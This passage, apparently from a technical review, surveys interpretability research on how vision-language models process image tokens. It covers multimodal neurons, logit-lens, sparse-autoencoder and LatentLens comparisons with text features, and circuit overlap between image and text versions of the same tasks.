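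### Whether the neurons emerged

On their project page, Schwettmann and colleagues write that joint training on images and text "is not required for the emergence of multimodal neurons". The neurons formed before GPT-J was connected to BEIT, although the word "emergence" could suggest otherwise. Text training had fixed both the pattern that unit 2019 responds to and the vector it adds, so anyone could have decoded "horses" and "ponies" from that vector before GPT-J processed any image. Only the input is new. The trained linear layer supplies vectors that lead, several layers later, to a state that makes the unit fire.

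Researchers coined the term "multimodal neuron" in 2021 for neurons in CLIP that fire for the same concept whether it appears as an image or as text, according to *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026). Schwettmann and colleagues use the term more broadly. They showed that their neurons fire on images and push the output toward matching words, but neither their paper nor its supplement reports testing the same neurons on matching text, such as a paragraph about horses.

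There is an indirect reason to think that the horse neuron did fire on text. During training, the gradient for its output vector $w_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i A_i^k\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i}$$

where $A_i^k$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $m_i$ is the MLP layer's output there. If the activation is always near zero, training hardly moves the vector from its random starting point, and a random vector would not decode to a list of horse words. The unit was therefore almost certainly active on some text where such words were useful.

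But that text may have had little in common with the picture. The unit might respond to reports of race results, and image tokens might trigger it through some part of the hidden state that text rarely uses. The adapted model very likely reuses the neuron's output side, but without a test on text, it is unclear whether pictures and descriptions of horses activate the neuron in the same way. Recording unit 2019 while GPT-J processes sentences about horses and other animals would settle much of this.

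### Other ways of finding the neurons

Later researchers looked for similar neurons in other VLMs. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied LLaVA, whose language model had been tuned on images, and InstructBLIP, whose developers kept the language model frozen. Their score needs no gradient:

$$s_{k,t} = A^k_{\text{last}}\,(W_u w_k)_t$$

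Here $A^k_{\text{last}}$ is the neuron's activation at the last position before the model writes token $t$, and $W_u$ is the final word-scoring matrix. The score is the amount the neuron adds directly to the logit of $t$.

For a photograph of a church, the top LLaVA neuron found by Pan and colleagues' method decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The top neurons found by Schwettmann's method decode mostly to unrelated fragments. Pan and colleagues also compared the top 100 neurons across five images containing the same object. In LLaVA, their method usually found over 20% in common, and Schwettmann's found under 10%.

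Most of Pan's neurons lie in the higher layers. This need not contradict the finding in GPT-J, since the two methods measure different stages. Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons at the image patches and include effects that pass through later layers, while Pan and colleagues score them where the model is about to write the word and count only the direct effect. A neuron that writes "church" at that point might also write it after a text prompt, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this or examine the base models.

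The neurons affect captions. Adding noise to the output vectors of five top neurons for "leaves" changed LLaVA's caption of a tree, while noise in five random neurons left it unchanged. The researchers could also edit the vectors to replace one word with another. After they used one photograph to change "bird" to "horse", LLaVA named a horse in a second bird photograph, but its description of a river scene did not change.

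Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, started from the image instead of the caption. They digitally painted an object out of a photograph and kept neurons whose activation at any image token fell by more than a threshold, then filtered these with a gradient score similar to Schwettmann's. They used 90 photographs of 30 kinds of object and studied MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2 as its language model.

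To compare the three methods, they added noise at the image positions to the same number of neurons selected by each method. The suppression score in the table below is the share of captions that no longer named the target object. The retention score is the share of captions of other pictures that still named their own object.

| | Schwettmann and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Sato and Takagi |
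|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by | Activation and gradient | Activation and direct effect on the word | Change when the object is painted out, then gradient |
| Main location in MiniGPT-4 | Earlier layers | Final layer | Middle to later layers |
| Suppression | 0.746 | 0.372 | 0.771 |
| Retention | 0.374 | 0.735 | 0.696 |
| Mean of the two | 0.560 | 0.554 | 0.734 |

Adding noise to the neurons selected by Schwettmann's method removed the target object almost as often as adding it to Sato and Takagi's, but it also damaged unrelated captions. Given a picture of a bear on rocks, MiniGPT-4 produced a long run of the letter R with noise in Schwettmann's neurons, and described "a large, dark-haired man" on the rocks with noise in Sato and Takagi's. Some of Schwettmann's neurons evidently support caption writing in general.

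The test put Pan's method at a disadvantage because it took a score designed for the last position and applied it at the image positions. The noise was also extreme. Sato and Takagi scaled it by factors of 40 to 120, while their threshold for a meaningful change in activation was between 0.8 and 2.5 in their listed examples. Noise that large shows that disturbing a neuron can disrupt a caption, but not that the caption needs the neuron.

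### Neurons that favour one kind of input

If visual training built neurons for images, a tuned VLM might contain some that respond only to image tokens. *MINER* (2024) describes itself as the first study of such modality-specific neurons in multimodal models and reports that masking them lowers performance. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5 on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples that activated it most and checked whether it had fired on image tokens, text tokens or both.

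To be classified, a neuron needed at least 80% of its top examples to be of one type. About 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% were textual and 5.5% were multimodal. Another 5.7% fired weakly on both images and text, and the remaining 69% had no clear type. Visual and textual neurons were most common in early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in late layers. One multimodal neuron fired both on image patches showing doughnuts and on words about them.

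This is close to the test on text that Schwettmann and colleagues didn't run, but the descriptions followed the images in the same input sequence. Attention heads could have copied information from the doughnut patches to the word "doughnuts", so the neuron may not fire on the word alone. The visual neurons aren't clear evidence of new circuitry either, because Xu and colleagues didn't examine the base model, and a neuron that doesn't fire on picture descriptions might still fire on computer code or legal text.

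In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper separation. They asked VLMs for the same fact in two ways, with a text-only question that named the subject and with a question that showed the subject in a picture. They then used Pan's score to list the 1,000 neurons that contributed most in each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two lists was only 0.022 in InstructBLIP and about 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

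The neurons for image questions and text questions overlapped less in InstructBLIP, whose language model stayed frozen, than in Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the language model on images. Separate neurons for the two kinds of question are therefore not evidence that adaptation built them.

The separation may not depend on how the model identifies the subject. When Fu and colleagues supplied the picture and named the subject in the question, InstructBLIP's list overlapped by about 0.93 with the list for the picture alone, and hardly at all with the text-only list. The presence of an image, or the change of prompt format that comes with it, seems to determine which neurons rank highest. Testing a question that names its subject alongside an irrelevant picture would help separate these explanations.

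Fu and colleagues argue that the VLMs store knowledge in separate pathways for each kind of input, but their editing results only partly support this. When they edited selected neurons in InstructBLIP to change facts, the model gave the new answer to 86% of questions with an image and 68% of text-only ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99% and 98%. In LLaVA, the neuron edits reached 97% and 93%, even though its two lists of neurons also overlapped little.

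Methods that select larger sets of weights find much more sharing. In a frozen Vicuna, Shukor and Cord ranked weights by their size and how active their inputs were, and kept the top 50% or 70% for each task. They measured overlap as the number of weights kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of image questions and 0.65 between image questions and plain captions. If each selection kept a random fraction $q$ of the weights, the expected overlap would be $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 at 50% and 0.54 at 70%.

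Replacing images with text reduced the overlap only slightly. But a large weight can rank highly for every input, which would raise all the overlap figures. Shukor and Cord also say they haven't ruled out a small number of weights specific to one kind of input.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, identified units important for reasoning in a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using geometry problems with diagrams, and in a text-only relative, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using word problems. Of the 6,312 units important in either model, 4,703 (74.5%) were important in both. Each unit is a row or column of a weight matrix. Most of the shared units belong to attention keys, so most are not MLP neurons like those in GPT-J.

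Disabling the shared units reduced accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark to zero in three VLMs. Disabling random units reduced it less. But the researchers had selected units whose removal changed the model's output on every test input, so the shared set may include units that the model needs for any task. The text-only model was also a related model trained further on mathematics, not the VLM's base model. The overlap therefore suggests only that both kinds of training preserved much of what the two models originally shared.

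## Whether image tokens are represented in the model's text features

A neuron that learned to fire on text about horses will fire on an image patch of a horse only if the patch's hidden state has the features the neuron responds to. If image tokens are represented with the same features as text, components trained on text could process them unchanged. If image tokens have a different format, something has to convert them, or visual training has to build components that process them directly.

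Schwettmann and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the image vectors entering GPT-J had no readable meaning, because their nearest words had little to do with the picture. Researchers have since tried other ways of reading image tokens, and they disagree about whether the tokens are text-like from the start, become text-like late in the network, or are text-like only in some models.

### Object names in the later layers

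Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5. They took 170 photographs that each contained a large labelled object, decoded the state at every object patch in every layer, and checked whether the top-scoring token was the object's name. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of object patches decoded to the right name. That layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was 6.5%, and the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29.

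Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises these figures, but requiring the exact label lowers them. For example, patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "swe" and "diam", probably the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond". Those words describe the patches well but may not match the dataset's label.

Venhoff and colleagues point out that the logit lens is also biased toward late layers. It can miss content that an early layer represents differently from the final layer, so a low score in layer 3 is little evidence that the state there differs from a text state.

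Neo and colleagues also tested where information about an object enters the language model. They replaced selected image tokens at the input with an average image token, then counted how many correct identifications became wrong. The objects covered about 2–4% of the picture. They kept only photographs in which LLaVA failed to name the object once noise covered it, so that the model could not guess the object from the background.

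| Image tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Describing the image | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object patches and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

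The information is mostly at and around the object's own position. Replacing the unusually long vectors made little difference, although earlier research had found that image encoders store information about the whole picture in them.

LLaVA seems to collect this information in its later layers. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and its neighbours to the final position in layers 1–10, performance did not change. It fell to 82% of the original level when they blocked this attention in layers 15–24, and to 67% when they blocked it in every layer. So the final position draws on the object patches at about the depth where they begin to decode to object names.

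This does not show that the attention heads copy the readable part of the state. In a picture of several apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those patches' tokens at the input left LLaVA's description unchanged, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions. The language model had evidently computed the numbers there but did not need them for its description.

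### Text features in a frozen Gemma

To avoid the logit lens's bias, Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on text for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their VLM combines CLIP with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and keeps both frozen, so visual training could not have changed the language model's text features.

At each layer $\ell$, they measured how well the text SAE could rebuild the image tokens:

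$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert v_i^{\ell} - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v_i^{\ell})\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $v_i^{\ell}$ is the state of image token $i$, $N$ is the number of image tokens, and $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v_i^{\ell})$ is the SAE's reconstruction. If the state is a combination of text features, the error should be about as low as for text. The researchers also measured what fraction of the dictionary's features each token activated. A text state activates very few, while a state in an unfamiliar format may weakly activate many. For comparison, they gave Gemma the relevant information about each picture in words.

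For a third measure, the researchers tested whether the active features matched the image. They discarded features that fire on a large share of inputs, then took the three that fired most strongly at any image position in each of 1,000 images. They asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three strongly matched something in the image.

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with text features in the early layers and that the model gradually maps them onto those features. Because the language model was frozen, such a mapping would reuse circuitry it already had.

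But each SAE was trained only on text states from its own layer. An image token that enters the network resembling a text state from layer 16 would score badly on the SAE for layer 1.

### Comparing image tokens with words in sentences

The LatentLens method, which Krojer and colleagues introduced, can detect such a case. The researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions of pictures through a language model and stored hidden states for individual words at eight different layers. To read an image token, they look for the stored states closest to it. The score is the cosine

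$$s = \frac{h_i^{(\ell')} \cdot r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_i^{(\ell')} \rVert \,\lVert r_{j,t}^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell')}$ is the state of image token $i$ at layer $\ell'$ and $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the state of word $t$ in description $j$ at layer $\ell$. The two layers can differ.

For a patch from a photograph of a clock tower, LatentLens compares the patch's state with all the stored ones and returns the closest, including the state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Attention has already added information from the earlier words to that state, so the patch matches gold clocks on a stone tower more than the word "clocks" on its own. For a similar patch of a church tower, LatentLens gave accurate descriptions at every layer, while the logit lens gave a few relevant tokens at a late layer.

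The difference is larger at the language model's input. For one randomly sampled patch in a VLM built from Llama 3 and CLIP, the closest descriptions were "a vase sitting on a square table", "water glass on a white tablecloth" and "cup and saucer on a wooden table". The closest vectors in the model's input vocabulary were those for "planted", "opies" and "avou", and the logit lens returned fragments such as "uzey".

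Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the methods. They gave it the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and each method's five highest-ranked words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was more loosely related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with comparison to the input vocabulary, and 24% with the logit lens.

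The judge is a model, and its criteria are lenient. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own in 84.4% of 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the interpretable matches referred to something visible at the patch, so a large share of tokens would still be interpretable under a stricter criterion.

The stored descriptions could also have inflated the score, because they all describe pictures and even a poor match returns a word for something that might be in a photograph. But the descriptions alone do not produce a high score. With the same descriptions, only 12% of tokens were interpretable after 100 of the projector's 12,000 training steps, compared with 71% at the end.

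Another control gave a higher baseline. Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. About 38% of its image tokens still counted as interpretable, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". For the comparable captioning model, the figure was 72%. Interpretable image tokens seem to come largely from training on captions, so a projector trained for another purpose may not produce them.

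### Why early image tokens match middle-layer text

Image tokens at the input were usually closest to text states from the middle of the network, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, most of the nearest neighbours at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, image tokens from every layer were closest to text states from layer 16.

The pattern makes sense because image tokens reach the language model with context already included. A word's input vector is the same in every sentence, so the early layers have to compute what the word means in this one. An image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so the vector for a patch showing clocks is closer to the vector for "clocks" after several layers of processing than to the word's input vector.

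Image tokens also changed little as they passed through the frozen models. The cosine similarity between an image token and its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Much of the late convergence found with SAEs could therefore come from text states moving toward the region where image tokens already are. If so, the frozen layers do much less translating than Venhoff and colleagues suppose.

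Nobody has shown that this explains the result in Gemma-2, which Krojer and colleagues did not study. One could test this explanation by applying the SAE from layer 16 or 18 to image tokens at the input, after scaling them to the length of text states.

Image tokens also seem to become interpretable in earlier layers first. After 1,000 training steps, 67% of them were interpretable in the first two layers examined, but only 17% were in deeper layers. After 6,000 steps, both figures were about 75%. The language model was frozen, so the projector must have learned first to produce text-like vectors and then vectors that stay text-like through later layers.

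### VLMs with tuned language models

Krojer and colleagues trained OLMo together with the projector to test whether image tokens become less text-like when the language model can change and so could learn to read a separate visual format. The share of interpretable image tokens rose by 5.5 percentage points, from 72.3% to about 78%. Changing the random seed moved it by only 0.4 points, so the rise is probably real, though it comes from one pair of models.

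Six publicly released VLMs, all with tuned language models, gave more varied results.

| VLM | Image tokens interpretable with LatentLens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

In all six VLMs, LatentLens had the highest average and the Mid-Layer Leap appeared. But in the two VLMs at the bottom of the table, about two-thirds of image tokens had no readable match, and some of the remaining third may only match generic words. These two VLMs may use a format that is less like text, or the stored descriptions may not cover what their image tokens represent. The two also differ from the other four in size, training data and image processing, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

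Tuning may also affect how much the language model changes image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the cosine similarity between an image token and its input vector fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 by the end, a much larger change than in the frozen models. The stored text states for this VLM came from its own tuned language model, so the comparison with them shows only that its image and text states are similar after tuning. Visual training could have moved both away from the base model's text states.

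### Late, early or never

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SAE measurements with more models. In frozen Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, image tokens again converged with text only in the later layers. In a frozen LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, they never converged. Reconstruction error stayed high at every layer, the tokens kept activating too many features, and few of the strongest features matched the picture.

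LatentLens reports nearly the opposite result for a closely related model. In a VLM combining LLaMA3-8B with the encoder DINOv2, which Kravets and colleagues also used, its method made 77% of image tokens interpretable, while the logit lens made only 7% interpretable. The two research groups used different projectors and training data, but the 7% and 77% figures come from the same VLM, so the difference between them is due entirely to the interpretation method.

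Vector length probably explains part of the disagreement. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the lengths of image tokens and word vectors entering the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the average length was 40 for image tokens and 1.08 for word vectors. In Qwen-2.5-VL, the averages were 57 and 0.86, and in two other VLMs image tokens were about six times as long as word vectors. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens were longer than word vectors in all nine VLMs they trained, and some image tokens in the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions had lengths above 100,000.

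Cosine similarity ignores a state's length, but the SAE's reconstruction error depends heavily on it. If a state becomes 37 times as long, as in LLaVA-1.5, and the SAE misses the same proportion of it, the squared error becomes about 1,370 times as large. A very long state can also activate more features, because an SAE feature fires when its match with the state exceeds a threshold, and the added length can push even weak matches over it. A state could therefore fail both tests because of its length, even if its direction were perfectly text-like.

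Long vectors also turn slowly. In most current language models, each layer rescales its input before processing it, so the size of the update does not grow with the length of the state. Li and colleagues derive the resulting change in direction:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

where $C$ is the length of the update, $\phi$ its angle to the state $h$, and $\theta$ the angle through which the state turns. Suppose the update has length 1 and is at right angles to the state. A word vector of length 1.08 turns by about 43 degrees, while an image token of length 40 turns by 1.4 degrees. This would help explain why image tokens changed so little in the frozen models.

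Length is unlikely to explain everything, because scaling a state up hardly affects which features match it best, yet in Gemma the match between feature descriptions and pictures also improved in late layers. The restriction to text states from the same layer could explain that improvement. None of Li and colleagues' four VLMs is built on Gemma, so the size of the difference in Gemma is unknown.

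A later Gemma model nevertheless showed early alignment in a test that compared images and text at the same layer. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues took the state for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted an average word's state. They adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its state at that layer, minus that of a plain grey image, pointed in the same direction. If GPT-5, which played no part in making the picture, recognised it as Jupiter, the word and the picture must have shared something at that layer.

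At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities. It had been told the category, so a random guess at the season would be right a quarter of the time. Without being told the category, it reliably recognised only animals. Some of the pictures also contained the word itself, so the shared content may sometimes be the look of printed text.

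In Gemma 3, recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. InternVL3 8B did not show this drop, so the pattern may be specific to Gemma 3. A failure of recognition may mean only that the search for a picture failed, and Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

This is good evidence that some text directions already have visual counterparts at layer 1. It does not show that ordinary photographs are mostly represented by those directions, because the researchers searched for pictures that matched them. Gemma 3 was also trained on images, unlike the frozen Gemma-2, so that training may have created the alignment at layer 1.

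| Study | Language model | Image tokens compared with | Where they look text-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5's, tuned | Final word-scoring matrix | Best around layer 26 of 33 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, frozen | Text features from the same layer | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, frozen | Text features from the same layer | At no layer |
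| Krojer and colleagues | Nine VLMs with frozen models, six with tuned ones | Words in sentences, from several layers | From the input in most VLMs |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, trained on images | A word's state at the same layer, with averages subtracted | From layer 1, for some concepts |

The evidence suggests that image tokens usually share some directions with text from the start, but that they have larger norms than text states and are most similar to text from deeper layers. Models probably differ in whether image tokens also need substantial conversion, and no study has yet applied all these measures to the same VLM.

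### Moving image tokens into text features

Kravets and colleagues also tried to make image tokens text-like during training. Their method, VISTA, keeps the encoder and language model frozen and trains a linear projector on the usual loss plus the text SAE's reconstruction error at the image positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\left\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v^{\ell}) - v^{\ell}\right\rVert_2^2$$

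$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer's words, and $M$ is a set of layers, here the first five. With this addition, image tokens matched text in reconstruction error and number of active features from the first layer on, even in LLaMA. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the share of images whose strongest features matched the picture roughly tripled.

The researchers then tested whether these features affect the model's output. They took 100 photographs and selected the image tokens inside a box around one object. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text feature for "cat" from those tokens in the first two or three layers. To replace it, they added the feature for another object, such as a dog. After this edit to one photograph of a cat on a couch, the model described a dog on a couch with a pillow.

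A judge model scored each description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description also contained invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. The table shows average scores.

| Encoder and language model | Removal: ordinary projector | Removal: VISTA | Replacement: ordinary projector | Replacement: VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
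| DINOv2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 1.56 |
| I-JEPA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| CLIP, Gemma-2-2B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, the edits usually worked, although about half of the successful removals in Gemma-2-2B came with invented details. For example, when the researchers removed the cat, the model described a person on the couch. This is causal evidence that a language model trained only on text can use a text feature at an image position to describe the picture, without any change to its weights.

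The edits mostly failed with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localization of objects. With Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the object's box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. Yet Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, depends mainly on tokens at and around the object. A possible explanation is that most of the usable information is near the object, but the token that most strongly activates any one text feature is often elsewhere.

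The failures with an ordinary projector are harder to interpret. Image tokens in an ordinary VLM may not use these text features in the early layers, or the edits may have been too small relative to the tokens. The researchers used the same edit strength with and without VISTA, and an edit of fixed size has less effect on a longer vector. VISTA's extra loss penalises squared error, so it probably also shortens the image tokens. Scaling each edit to the token's length would show how much of the difference comes from the features themselves.

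Text-like image tokens did not consistently improve the VLMs. VISTA raised GQA accuracy from 41.0% to 51.6% with LLaMA and DINOv2, but lowered it from 49.6% to 44.2% with Gemma-2-9B and CLIP. The gains with LLaMA might also come from shorter vectors, since Li and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5's scores just by matching the length of image token vectors to that of text token vectors.

### From a shared format to shared circuits

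Most of this evidence measures similarity, and a state can resemble a text state without the model using the resemblance. Krojer and colleagues say they did not test whether the content they read from image tokens affects what a VLM does. The similarities are also partial. At layer 16 in several of their VLMs, one cluster of image tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.35–0.4 with their best match, and another had 0.15–0.2. At a cosine of 0.4, the matching direction accounts for 16% of the image token's squared length ($0.4^2$). The model could be relying on parts of the other 84%.

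The interpretability of image tokens also does not track performance. VLMs with DINOv2 had image tokens about as interpretable as those with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8. Either DINOv2's tokens lack details that a judge looking at single patches would not notice were missing, or the language model makes less use of those tokens.

Some evidence suggests that text-like image tokens matter more to performance. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) divides image tokens into groups, including "alive" tokens, which lie near text in a two-dimensional map of the states, and "dead" tokens, which form isolated clusters. Removing randomly chosen alive tokens lowered performance noticeably more than removing the same number of dead ones. But alive tokens probably also contain more information about the picture, so their similarity to text may not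 be the reason they matter.

An example from a frozen OLMo with CLIP comes closer to showing that the model processes image tokens with computations it learned from text. At a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato". The model appears to have predicted the next word at an image position, as it would after reading "couch" in a sentence. This is a single case, but text training would have taught this kind of prediction, and the frozen model had only its text-trained weights to use.

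Even if image tokens and text tokens use the same features, different circuits could read them. Suppose the "horse" direction is available from layer 5 when the prompt contains the word and from layer 18 when it contains a photograph. An attention head in layer 8 could read the direction from the word but not from the photograph, so a head in a later layer would have to carry the same information from the photograph to the answer. The model would then have fewer layers left for further reasoning about the image, which could make its answers about images less accurate. Visual training could build that later head, or strengthen one that text training had already produced, without changing the "horse" direction.

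## The same task posed as an image and as text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why VLMs usually do worse when the same information comes as an image instead of text. They built five tasks that could be posed in either form and compared the circuits that three VLMs used for each version. The image and text circuits had few components in common, but parts of them were interchangeable.

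### Five tasks in two versions

Each prompt has three parts: the data (the text or image that the question is about), the query (the question itself), and the answer position (the last token, where the model generates its answer). In the counting task, the data might be the list "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of those objects, and the query asks how many trees there are. The table gives each VLM's accuracy on the text version, then on the image version.

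| Task | Data as text | Data as an image | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of seven objects | Picture of the objects | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | "56 + 14" | The same sum printed on white | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour by position | Description of four objects in a row | Computer-drawn scene | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
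| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Picture of the scene | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

Pixtral did better on images than on text in two of the tasks and did badly on arithmetic in both forms, so the gap is common but not universal.

The circuit method compares the same position across many prompts, so the researchers fitted every prompt in a task to a template. For example, they cut each scene description to exactly 20 tokens. They also checked the photographs by hand and removed those that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

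Qwen2-VL's language model started from weights trained only on text, while Nikankin and colleagues describe Gemma 3's language model as trained on images from the start.

### Finding a circuit

The researchers treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component at every position. To find which components matter for a prompt, they pair it with a second prompt from the same task that has a different answer, such as a list with three trees instead of two. One could patch one component's output from the second prompt into the first and measure how far the model shifts toward the wrong answer, but doing this for every component would take too many runs.

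Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did for neurons in GPT-J. The version with integrated gradients gives component $u$ the score

$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's outputs on the first and second prompts. $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. The subscript $i$ marks a derivative from a run whose input vectors lie $i$ fifths of the way from the second prompt to the first. If a component's output differs by 2 between the prompts and the average derivative is 0.3, its score is 0.6. A single gradient describes only small changes, so averaging over five points better estimates the large change from one prompt to the other.

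The researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring components. They then run the model on new prompts, with every component outside the circuit giving its output from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

averaged over prompts, where $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}$ from a run in which every component gives its output from the second prompt. Suppose the intact model favours the right answer by 5, the fully patched model favours the wrong one by 5, and the circuit favours the right one by 3. Faithfulness is then $(3+5)/(5+5) = 0.8$.

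For each task and version, the researchers chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. They report that these circuits contain an average of 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, although the 15 pairs of sizes in their appendix average about 5% and 13%.

### Measuring the overlap

To compare a text circuit $C_T$ with an image circuit $C_I$, the researchers use the same ratio as Shukor and Cord, the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

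$$J = \frac{|C_T \cap C_I|}{|C_T \cup C_I|}$$

Large circuits overlap by chance, so they also compute $J_{\text{rand}}$ for random circuits of the same sizes and rescale:

$$N = \frac{J - J_{\text{rand}}}{1 - J_{\text{rand}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the circuits share no more than random ones would, and 1 means that they are identical.

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, of which 70 are in the text circuit and 150 in the image circuit. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 10.5 components, out of about 209.5 that are in at least one circuit, so $J_{\text{rand}}$ is about 0.05. If the real circuits share 30 components, $J$ is $30/190 = 0.158$ and $N$ is 0.11. In this case 43% of the text circuit is also in the image circuit, even though a score of 11% could be read as near-total separation.

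The researchers computed $N$ separately for heads and neurons in each part of the prompt, then averaged the two. By this measure, the circuits shared an average of 18% of their components. The overlap was almost zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position.

The difference in circuit size limits these scores. Even if the image circuit in the example contained the whole text circuit, $J$ would be only $70/150 = 0.47$ and $N$ would be 0.44. The same calculation for the 15 pairs of circuit sizes in the appendix gives maximum scores between 0.19 and 1, with an average of 0.38, which is also the average overlap at the answer position. If the size ratios at that position matched those of the whole circuits, the text circuits' answer components would on average lie almost entirely inside the image circuits.

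The ratios probably do not match. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger image circuits to the number of image tokens, which would put most of the extra components at the data positions. The two circuits could then be about equal in size at the answer position, and the 38% figure would reflect a real difference between them. But the appendix gives only total sizes, so the limit could still matter for the query and answer figures. It does not matter for the data positions, where the overlap is about what chance would produce.

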